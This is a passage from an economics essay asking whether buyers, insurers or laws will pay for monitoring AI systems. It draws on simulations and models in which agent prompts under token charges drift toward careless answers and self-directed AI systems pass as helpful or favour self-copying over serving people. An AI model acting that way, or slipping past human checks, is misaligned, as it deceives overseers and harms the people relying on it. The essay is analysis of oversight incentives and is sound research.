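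Under the break-even rule, whether the firm buys the check still depends on its share of the harm. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious error, the expert catches 80% of these, and each missed error causes $5,000 of harm. The check is then worth $200 per report to society. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm, through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers, the check is worth only $20 to the firm, so it will not spend $50 on it. As the firm's share of the harm approaches zero, the most it can justify spending on verification also approaches zero, however large the total harm.

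Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational" under such conditions, because the firm keeps the gains while others carry much of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses, so that reckless competitors cannot undercut careful ones.

Checking can still be worth buying when automation gets cheaper. In the example, the expert charges $50 and prevents the same harm whether the agent's work costs $40 or 40 cents. The pressure on monitoring comes mainly from volume. A firm that orders a hundred times as many reports needs a hundred times as many expert hours to check them, and experts' wages will rise if many firms do this at once. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge quality, and senior staff turn their knowledge into training data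 for systems that replace them.

Automated checks could relieve the shortage, since a model can screen a million tokens for a few cents. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors. The economic case against monitoring is therefore strongest for failures that only an expensive human reviewer would catch.

The same paper also gives companies a reason to invest in verification. If anyone can produce reports, code or designs for little more than the cost of computing, sellers cannot earn much from the output alone, but they can earn more by showing that it is right and accepting liability if it is wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a firm's most defensible technology, because experienced reviewers and reliable records of past outcomes are hard for a competitor to copy. A bank might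 pay well for a contract review that comes with a guarantee, while a website that publishes large amounts of unchecked text and loses little when some of it is false would have less reason to pay for one.

### Experiments and models of selection among AI systems

Alchian's mechanism can work without anyone understanding it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with AI agents that knew nothing about the market they were in. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

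An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer and used tokens for free. In another, they paid one unit per output token and lost nothing for mistakes. In a third group, for comparison, the researchers removed two agents at random each round, so profit had no effect on selection. They ran each version ten times.

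| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes under random removal were not statistically significant, though rewording alone may have improved accuracy somewhat. Final accuracy in each market differed significantly from final accuracy under random removal. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed although nobody rewarded wrong answers. Working carefully uses tokens, so the agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. Some of the surviving prompts told the agent to show no reasoning and answer as quickly as possible.

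Monitoring also uses resources that a seller could save. Sellers face conditions like those in the market that charged for tokens when customers pay per answer and cannot tell whether anyone checked it, and conditions closer to the market with fines when customers notice errors and demand refunds. The experiment cannot show which is more common in business. It used one model and one kind of task, and its customers could not switch suppliers. Many deployers are charged for both tokens and errors, but the experiment had no market that combined the two. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing that combination next.

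Most real buyers see some of a product's faults and miss others. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows mathematically how much can go wrong when they miss some. In its imagined economy, AI-controlled machines make consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how it divides its output between the two, and new machines inherit the software with occasional small errors. Software that devotes more output to new machines spreads faster but leaves fewer goods for people.

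When buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do, machines that make too many machines sell for less, so profit-seeking firms use fewer of them and the faulty software disappears. But the efficient economy becomes unstable if buyers see only an imperfect measure of each machine's output, even a very precise one. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

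The result depends on small deviations. As a deviation gets smaller, its advantage in reproduction shrinks, but the price penalty shrinks much faster because buyers can hardly detect small deviations. Suppose a deviation of size *e* has an advantage of *e* and a penalty of 20*e*². A deviation of 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it dies out, but a deviation of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads. Further small deviations can then follow.

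A seller could erode monitoring in the same way. Customers might notice if it cancelled every check, but its staff could read 99 answers a week instead of 100, then 98 a month later, saving a little each time at almost no risk. The extreme outcome in Ely and Szentes is less relevant to today's customers, because it depends on machines that pass uncorrected errors to their successors, whereas developers choose which models to train and can reverse a change. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, keeps the AI's aims fixed instead of letting them evolve, and finds that prices then partly restrain misbehaviour.

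Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate how accurately people must distinguish good behaviour from bad for selection to favour the good. In their model, families of AI systems compete for resources. Helpful systems use some of their resources to provide a service to people, while self-directed systems use everything to copy themselves. Occasionally, every member of a family fails at once. People then restore some of the systems, trying to choose the helpful ones but sometimes choosing wrongly.

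Let *k* be the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and *x* the chance of a shared failure in each generation of systems. If the systems cannot recover without people and receive no other reward, selection favours some helpfulness only when people's accuracy exceeds

((1 − *x*)*k* + *x*) / ((1 − *x*)*k* + 2*x*).

If the cost is 10% and the chance of failure is 2%, people must be right roughly 86% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the chance of failure falls to 1%, they must be right roughly 92% of the time, because there are fewer occasions on which helpful systems' behaviour brings a benefit.

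People can also reward helpful systems in normal times. Selection then favours complete helpfulness if

reward × (2 × accuracy − 1) ≥ cost.

The required reward depends on how accurately people judge systems, because self-directed systems collect the reward whenever people mistake them for helpful ones. To offset a 10% cost, people who are right 80% of the time must offer a reward of about 17% of a system's normal resources, while people who are right 60% of the time must offer 50%. By analogy, a price premium that exactly covers the cost of monitoring is enough only if buyers never mistake an unmonitored seller for a monitored one.

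Telling the systems apart also takes effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who skip the effort do better than those who make it, and the careful people eventually die out. A customer who leaves it to others to read audit reports has a similar advantage. But the model works over human generations, while a company can change its purchasing policy in a month, so the model is mainly useful here for the direction of the pressure rather than its speed.

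Customers might resist that pressure by refusing to deal with unmonitored sellers. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated such refusals in a farming game played by AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Half of the 100 farms grew barley and half grew hops, and a farm had to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms closed, and farms that had invested more were more likely to fill the vacancies. Each new farm inherited the written principles of the farm that had expanded, and agents also revised their principles during the game.

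Chassang ran ten 100-round games with each of four sets of starting principles. Under all four, farms were supposed to give humans at least half of their beer, although the last set allowed a smaller share in some trades.

| Starting principles | Share of beer that went to humans | Total beer for humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
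| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Apply the full restrictions only while average sharing is high | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusal slowed the decline in sharing but did not stop it under any of these principles. Rejecting partners also reduced farms' beer production. Humans received hardly more beer under the third set of principles than under the second, although their share was higher.

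Chassang's mathematical analysis explains why refusal tends to break down. A farm that stops rejecting selfish partners can make more trades, and its principles spread if nobody punishes it for relaxing the rule. Farms can prevent this by also refusing partners who don't follow the rule, which protects the population against a rare newcomer. But these strict farms do badly whenever they become a minority, because they give away beer and turn down trades. In a simplified version with ten farms that give away half of their output, strict farms make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time in the long run. Farms that stop sharing and stop refusing partners when they are outnumbered can last much longer.

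This suggests that buyers who want monitoring would do better to insist on it together, and to accept less when few others insist. The analogy best fits case 3 of the break-even table, where most of the benefit goes to outsiders, because a farm gains nothing by giving beer to humans. It also depends on the generous assumption that each farm can read its partner's principles before trading. Chassang acknowledges that publishing principles does not prove that an AI agent applies them to every decision. The rounds also cannot be read as years, because Chassang set high rates of closure and revision to make the simulations cheaper.

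### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Firms can also give up a costly commitment before competition has reduced their market share. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company promises to take as its models become more capable. It once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

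This fits the prediction that a company will abandon a burden its rivals do not share. No rule required other developers to pause, so Anthropic would have fallen behind by pausing alone. But Anthropic's managers based their choice on what they expected competitors to do, whereas Alchian's mechanism works even when nobody looks ahead. Foresight can speed up the process, because a firm can change course before it loses customers.

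The stated reason concerned competitors rather than customers, so the case is weak evidence of what customers would pay for. A pause also costs far more than monitoring because it delays the whole product, while Anthropic's newest automated checks add about 1% to computing costs. The new policy centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic kept a commitment to report on its risks but dropped the promise that could have stopped its work. If other companies behave the same way, competition will remove the most expensive precautions first and may leave cheap monitoring in place.

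### Where buyers can see monitoring and reward it

Everything Alchian said about selection is compatible with expecting customers to pay for monitoring. Selection favours whatever brings in more money than it costs, and buyers help decide what does. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, fines for mistakes produced a far more accurate population, although nobody told the agents about the fines. In Ely and Szentes's model economy, perfectly informed buyers drive out faulty machines through ordinary prices.

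Unlike natural selection, buyers and developers can also look ahead. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare the evolution of AI to the domestication of animals, where people choose which animals to breed. A farmer who wants calm dogs can breed them even if aggressive dogs would do better in the wild. By the same reasoning, a hospital or bank that wants a closely monitored assistant can buy one and keep its maker in business, provided it can tell which assistants are closely monitored.

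The required accuracy can be high even when monitoring is worth more than it costs. In case 1, monitoring costs $4,000 and is worth $6,000 to the buyer. Suppose half of all sellers monitor, and buyers rely on a label that identifies each kind of seller correctly 80% of the time. A labelled seller has an 80% chance of being monitored and an unlabelled one a 20% chance, so the label is worth 60% of $6,000, or $3,600. Monitored sellers carry the label 80% of the time and unmonitored sellers 20% of the time, so monitoring raises a seller's expected income by 60% of $3,600, or $2,160. A seller that spends $4,000 on monitoring therefore loses $1,840 on average. For monitoring to pay in this example, the label must be right about 91% of the time.

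## The case that liability, insurance or law must create the demand

Supporters of a third view accept that private firms can monitor AI well, but they expect customers alone to fund too little monitoring, so courts, insurers or legislators would have to make up the difference. A label that is right 91% of the time is hard to produce, and even a perfect label gives a self-interested buyer no reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Both Hanson and Catalini et al. also turn to liability law where people other than the customer would bear much of the harm.

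### Changing the buyer's decision

Liability raises the buyer's share of the loss, insurance replaces a rare loss with a yearly premium, and a mandate removes the buyer's choice about whether to monitor. In case 3 of the break-even table, monitoring cost $4,000 a year and prevented $25,000 of expected harm, but only 6% of that harm fell on the buyer. The next table uses the same invented figures but changes the law or the insurance. It assumes that insurers charge 25% more than expected claims to cover their costs and profit.

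| The buyer's position in case 3 | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does the buyer pay $4,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Bears 6% of the loss | $1,500 | No |
| Bears 16% of the loss | $4,000 | Just |
| Liable for everything, but owns only $1 million | $2,500 | No |
| Liable and fully insured, with a lower premium for monitored systems | $31,250 | Yes |
| Liable and fully insured, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |

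Monitoring would break even if courts made the buyer pay about 11% of the losses that now fall on outsiders, which would raise the buyer's share of total losses from 6% to 16%. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so a small firm facing a $10 million claim may still find monitoring too expensive.

Victims also have to prove what went wrong, and contracts can move losses away from the party best placed to prevent them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that developers cap their liability in contracts, which leaves the remaining risk with deployers and then consumers. It also cites a count by Testudo, an insurer of AI risks, showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Some of those suits concern copyright in training data,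 and monitoring a deployed system would not prevent them.

Insurance can make the benefit of monitoring visible every year as a lower premium. In the fourth row, monitoring cuts the buyer's premium from $62,500 to $31,250. In the last row, the insurer ignores monitoring, and the buyer has no financial reason to pay for it.

A firm with $1 million in assets would not volunteer for the $62,500 policy, because the failure costs it only $5,000 a year on average. Compulsory insurance would remove that option. A direct legal duty to monitor works differently, by adding a penalty to the buyer's calculation. If a regulator inspects a fraction *e* of firms each year and imposes a fine *F* on those that do not monitor, the buyer complies when

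*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* + *e* × *F* ≥ *c*.

In case 3 the shortfall is $2,500. A regulator that inspects one firm in twenty would therefore need a fine of at least $50,000.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have shaped safety practice in other industries. CSIS points out that fire insurance underwriters founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that private bodies like it still draft the fire codes that state and local governments adopt. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

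According to the research institute LawAI, insurers can influence their clients by requiring them to follow a safety standard, charging safer clients less, and auditing or directly monitoring them. Each of these gives a client a reason to buy checks even if its own customers haven't asked for them.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, wants to build the same arrangement for AI. Its essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) presents insurance, standards and audits as parts of one system. An insurer loses money when a client's AI fails, so it has a reason to write demanding standards and to check that clients meet them.

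Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, whose authors include AIUC's founders, explains why suppliers would pay for safeguards. Large companies often refuse to buy from uninsured suppliers, so a supplier that wants their contracts must find an insurer, and the insurer can insist on safeguards. Demand still begins with the customer in this account, but the customer only has to ask for proof of insurance and can leave the technical judgement to the underwriter.

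The same article acknowledges that insurers lack sophisticated models of the risks of the most advanced AI. An insurer that cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces expected claims cannot offer the right discount for it. The buyer would then fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table above.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to join certification to insurance. Several organisations take part, but AIUC performs most of the work.

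| Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with outside partners |
| Finding and closing gaps before the test | AIUC, together with the client |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Collecting audit evidence and reporting on it | An auditor such as Schellman |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance for the agent | AIUC |

Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, describes the certification process from the firm's point of view in *What is AIUC-1?*. The client first chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with those that could do the most damage. AIUC reviews the client's policies and technical safeguards and helps the client add what is missing. It then attacks the agent to test for false statements, leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, before the auditor makes its assessment.

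Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Its announcement mentions quarterly tests of the agent's behaviour and thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls under the same scheme.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1's full audit is annual and that the certificate reflects only that audit. He advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results. The quarterly retests give AIUC-1 an advantage over a certificate based on a single examination, because developers change their agents so often.

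AIUC's many roles create a conflict of interest, although its founders answer that AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this incentive to certify carefully depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with AIUC's chief executive, traditional insurers back AIUC's policy for the voice-software company ElevenLabs. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. The claim that it is the world's first comes from AIUC.

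Zeltser thinks a vendor's clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it. If he is right, AIUC-1 still depends mainly on customers, and insurance is not yet an independent source of demand. It would be one if certified agents cost much less to insure than similar uncertified ones, because vendors would then have a reason to pay for testing even when no buyer asked for it.

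### Cover sold and cover withdrawn

The market for AI insurance is still small. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist policies at $25–50 million per client. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of Testudo says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. CSIS reports that OpenAI is covered for up to roughly $300 million.

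These limits exist partly because many products run on the same general-purpose models, called foundation models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If failures are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year. If every client uses the same model and all fail together, the insurer may go a century without a claim and then face 1,000 at once. The average cost is $5 million a year in both cases, but the insurer would need a very large reserve to cover the shared failure.

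Some insurers examine the systems they cover. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover, according to CSIS. The Hindustan Times article describes underwriters' simulation tests as in effect an audit of the technology. It adds that even a policy far smaller than the possible loss can reassure regulators and investors, because an outside party has examined the risk and accepted part of it.

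Newer products combine insurance with monitoring or offer cover to smaller firms. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would pay for its own monitoring mistakes, so it has a stronger reason to monitor carefully than a supplier that sells only software. Cowbell plans to sell AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says Cowbell's policy may cover events such as an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data or running up usage charges.

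Insurers are preparing to remove coverage for AI risks from ordinary policies. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard wording that insurers can use in general liability policies to exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

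Insurers are allowed to exclude AI, but not every policy does. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. The law firm Stewarts found in December 2026 that few cyber policies had exclusions that would stop the victim of an AI agent's attack from claiming. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), Stewarts is less confident that the company operating the agent would be covered, because its own cyber policy may not cover attacks on others.

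Excluding AI losses from general insurance policies could increase demand for monitoring. In case 1 of the break-even table, monitoring was worth $6,000 a year to the buyer and cost $4,000. If a general policy paid for 80% of the buyer's loss and charged the same premium with or without monitoring, monitoring would save the buyer only $1,200, and the buyer would cancel it. An AI exclusion would put the full loss back on the buyer and make monitoring worth its price again.

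This works only if the buyer knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, argues that many firms have lost cover without realising it and that most have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). A firm that does notice may decide not to use AI at all. CSIS considers this a serious danger because many businesses will not undertake activities they cannot insure.

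### Why an insurer may not pay for a better audit

An insurer may earn more by not examining the firms it insures closely, even if it knows how to judge them. *Insuring the Fallback* explains why with a model of professional firms, such as radiology practices, whose staff are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. A firm promises to compensate its clients for mistakes its staff miss, and an insurer covers part of that compensation. The insurer can audit training logs, staffing and drills to check whether the staff are still skilled enough.

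In the paper's scenario, an AI system fails on a quarter of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that staff miss. Skilled staff miss about 16% of failures. An average firm in the profession, counting skilled and unskilled firms equally, misses about 49%. The scenario has no currency, but its units can stand for millions of dollars. The firm then promises $3 million, of which the insurer carries $1.8 million, and the insurer adds 25% to expected claims. For a skilled firm, the formulas give these results:

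| How the insurer sets the premium | Premium | Expected claims | Insurer's margin before paying for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole profession, no audit | $167,000 | $44,000 | $123,000 |
| Average for the whole profession, perfect audit | $55,000 | $44,000 | $11,000 |
| Average for firms that give the guarantee, with or without an audit | $55,000 | $44,000 | $11,000 |

In the first two rows, a perfect audit moves $112,000 from the insurer to the skilled firm. In the last row, only skilled firms give the guarantee, so the insurer already charges the right premium and an audit changes nothing.

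The skilled firm would pay for an audit, but its $112,000 saving is not enough to support a bargain with the insurer. The firm would have to give the insurer the whole saving to make up for the insurer's lost margin, and then pay for the audit. A bargain becomes possible because a better audit also lets the firm offer credible guarantees on more jobs, which benefits the firm and its clients.

In this scenario, the gain from extra jobs justifies only a modest audit. The joint profit of the firm and insurer is highest when the audit has a 6.5% chance of revealing the firm's skill, or 8% if clients' gains are counted too. Under the scenario's cost formula, the 6.5% audit costs about $740, while a perfect one costs $175,000. These numbers are assumptions rather than estimates, so they can't be used to judge how much auditing real insurers should do. More generally, some auditing would raise the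 joint profit of the firm and insurer.

Competition might weaken the problem, since a rival insurer could attract skilled firms by charging them less. According to the paper, unskilled firms would then gradually leave, moving the market from the first row of the table towards the last. Skilled firms would stop overpaying, but the insurer would still earn nothing extra from an audit.

In a paper, Andreas Bauer proposes a disclosure standard under which an insurance policy could state how thoroughly the insurer examines the client and price that work separately from the amount of cover. Bauer finds no professional liability policy that currently does this.

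Clients who can read the insurer's findings have less need of the firm's guarantee. In the scenario, when none of the findings reach clients, guarantees are possible on the largest share of jobs if the audit is perfect. When 70% of the findings reach clients, that share is largest if the audit has only a 25.5% chance of success. A disclosure rule would therefore support the guarantee better by revealing how closely the insurer looked than by revealing everything it found.

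### Regulatory markets

A government can create demand without designing the checks itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what they call regulatory markets in 2019. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes the arrangement in roughly four steps:

1. The government chooses an outcome, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers.
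2. Private regulators develop technical requirements and tests to achieve it, and the government licenses those whose methods work.
3. Every AI company covered by the law must hire one of the licensed regulators and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

The AI company still chooses its regulator, so private regulators compete on price and convenience. Hadfield hopes that steady revenue will attract investment in better ways to test and monitor AI, which governments lack the money and expertise to develop. In an ordinary audit market, auditors can expect that revenue only if customers want audits.

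US securities regulation has a similar structure. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes and enforces rules for the firms that trade securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. But the Authority has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several private regulators in each field, partly so that the government can close one without leaving AI companies unregulated.

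Competition could also encourage leniency, since AI companies would prefer an undemanding regulator. Hadfield answers that a regulator loses its entire market share if the government revokes its licence. Like the profit margin in Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, the licence gives the seller something valuable to lose by cheating.

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) criticises a voluntary plan similar to this one. Under the proposals it discusses, AI companies could choose to have a licensed independent verification organisation examine their systems, in return for a better reputation and sometimes legal protection. Stout argues that such verifiers need access to private systems, power to demand information and authority to withdraw certificates, so a plan that looks like a market would depend on extensive state enforcement. The verifiers would also have an incentive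 to please the companies that pay them.

Stout also objects to checking whole systems because the danger often comes from particular capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks, and from the people who gain access to them. He worries that a few licensed verifiers could slow the spread of AI tools that defend against attacks. He suggests instead clear rules against specific misuse, and perhaps identity checks for users of the most sensitive capabilities. These measures could still create work for private monitors, because a developer would have to watch for suspicious use.

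Hadfield's paper, which came before Stout's article, answers some of these points. She agrees that the plan needs the state, and writes that its integrity depends entirely on the government's capacity to supervise private regulators. She expects this to be easier than supervising AI companies directly, because private regulators would be fewer, would have to share data to keep their licences, and would have a reason to report competitors' false claims. She thinks industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones.

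That answer is most convincing where failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars across private regulators within a few years. Comparing regulators is much harder when failures are rare. Suppose a private regulator has twenty clients like the buyer in case 3. If its monitoring is useless, it can expect one client failure every ten years, and if it prevents half of all failures, one every twenty. A government that saw a single failure in a decade could not tell whether it had licensed a good regulator. It would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, which requires much of the expertise that regulatory markets were supposed to make unnecessary.

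### Audit laws and the White House accord

Most recent measures fall short of Hadfield's plan. Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot programme, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. The law gives companies that fear lawsuits a reason to buy verification, but it doesn't guarantee that any will.

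California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a similar exchange. A developer certified by a state-approved private body could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would have had the state enrol AI auditors and receive complaints about them. This might make audits more trustworthy, but it would not oblige any company to buy one.

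A law that reduces certified companies' liability gives companies a reason to get certified, but it can also weaken their incentive to prevent failures. Suppose a company expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages, and a certificate would halve that. The company would pay up to $5,000 a year for the certificate. But each failure would then cost it half as much, so it would have less reason to buy monitoring beyond what the certificate requires. Such a law increases safety only if the certifier's requirements prevent more harm than the liability they replace.

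AI Frontiers recommends mandatory insurance instead, because companies would usually choose and pay their own verifiers under these laws. An insurer that approves a dangerous system has to pay the resulting claims. But for the largest risks, mandatory insurance could require more cover than any insurer sells. *Insuring the Fallback* also gives a reason to doubt that insurers would audit closely unless the law also rewarded them for doing so.

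Illinois's SB 315 takes a more direct approach and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Companies under this duty must pay for an audit every year whether or not they value the result. There may be few such companies if the duty applies only to developers of the most capable models. If ten developers each bought the limited audit that Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 to $600,000, they would spend $3–6 million a year in total, which could support a few specialist firms.

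The European Union's AI Act creates demand for outside assessment in only some of the uses it lists as high-risk, because developers can assess many of these systems themselves. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and some products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment under other EU laws. The duties will also take effect later than planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies that buy assessments before then are preparing for a duty that doesn't yet apply, and another postponement could cause some of them to wait.

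In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. If they keep their word, auditors will gain six wealthy customers. But the accord has no legal force, so a signatory that stopped paying would risk embarrassment rather than a penalty. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, which shows that a developer may revise a voluntary commitment when competitors do not share it. The accord reduces this competitive pressure among the six signatories, but not the pressure from developers who did not sign.

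### When a mandate buys little

A law that requires audits may not produce them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13.

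The missing reports do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one to which it does not apply. An employer that wants to avoid the cost can exploit this uncertainty.

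This discretion makes *e* very small in the inequality for mandates, because an inspector who finds no audit still has to show that the employer needed one. Even a large fine then adds little to the expected cost of ignoring the law. A public register of the tools each employer uses would make missing audits easier to identify. A duty on the tool's seller would also help, since a city could check a few dozen sellers more easily than thousands of employers.

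An audit mandate can also fail if the law does not specify what the audit must check. Hadfield observes that governments have not specified in technical detail what companies must do to avoid liability for algorithmic bias, although researchers have studied the subject for years. A company that must buy an unspecified audit has an incentive to choose the cheapest one that satisfies the law, which may produce documents without reducing risk. Audit fees and the number of certificates are therefore poor measures of a mandate's success. A better test would compare how often systems fail before and after the mandate takes effect, or in places with and without it.

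## Whether buyers can tell real monitoring from its appearance

Buyers of monitoring, like governments that order audits, can see the certificate more easily than the checking behind it. A restaurant meal is an experience good because diners learn how good it is by eating it. Monitoring is closer to a credence good, Michael Darby and Edi Karni's 1973 term for a purchase whose value is hard to judge even afterward, such as a car repair that may not have been needed.

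In case 1 of the break-even table, a buyer learns little from a year without failures. The chance of such a year is 98% without monitoring and 99% with it. A buyer who starts out thinking it equally likely that a supplier monitors or only pretends to should be 50.3% confident that the monitoring is real after one year without failures, and 52.5% confident after ten. Reaching 90% would take about 216 such years. A failure is more informative, because it is twice as likely without monitoring, but it lowers the buyer's confidence only from 50% to 33%.

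Some buyers can test a monitor themselves. A deployer could plant ten forbidden requests in its traffic and count how many the monitor flags. A monitor that catches half of them would miss all ten in only about one test in a thousand, so a count of zero would expose a supplier that checks nothing. This works for automated checks and for faults the buyer knows how to produce. It is less reliable when staff read a random 1% of conversations, because they have only about a 10% chance of reading any of the ten. A deployer also cannot easily test the checks a developer runs inside its own business, or any check for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

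### Why careful sellers may leave the market

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars as his main example of how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer even less.

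The same can happen with monitoring. Suppose five sellers each spend between nothing and $4,000 a year per customer on monitoring. Each seller's monitoring is worth one and a half times what the seller spends on it to the buyer. Buyers know the average value but can't tell the sellers apart, and a seller leaves when the price no longer covers its costs.

| Round | Yearly cost of the remaining sellers' monitoring | Average worth to buyers, which sets the price | Who leaves |
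|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 | $3,000 | The $4,000 seller |
| 2 | $0, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 | $2,250 | The $3,000 seller |
| 3 | $0, $1,000, $2,000 | $1,500 | The $2,000 seller |
| 4 | $0, $1,000 | $750 | The $1,000 seller |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |

Only the seller that does no monitoring survives. Every buyer in this market would have paid for the $4,000 service, which was worth $6,000, so harm to outsiders did not cause the failure. A real seller may also find it easier to cut its monitoring and keep selling under the same description than to leave the market.

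*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard objection from economics. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so and charge more. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best also has a reason to offer proof, and eventually only the worst offer none. In practice this process often stops early. Sellers publish favourable results, delay or hide unfavourable ones, and make their products hard to compare. An AI developer can advertise a high benchmark score and leave out how the model performs on the customer's kind of work.

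An outside certifier might supply the missing proof, but it may not earn the most by revealing everything it knows. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows this for a single certifier that can test quality perfectly, sets a fee and decides in advance how much to disclose. In an invented example, 100 sellers offer monitoring with values spread evenly from $0 to $6,000, and they cannot change its quality.

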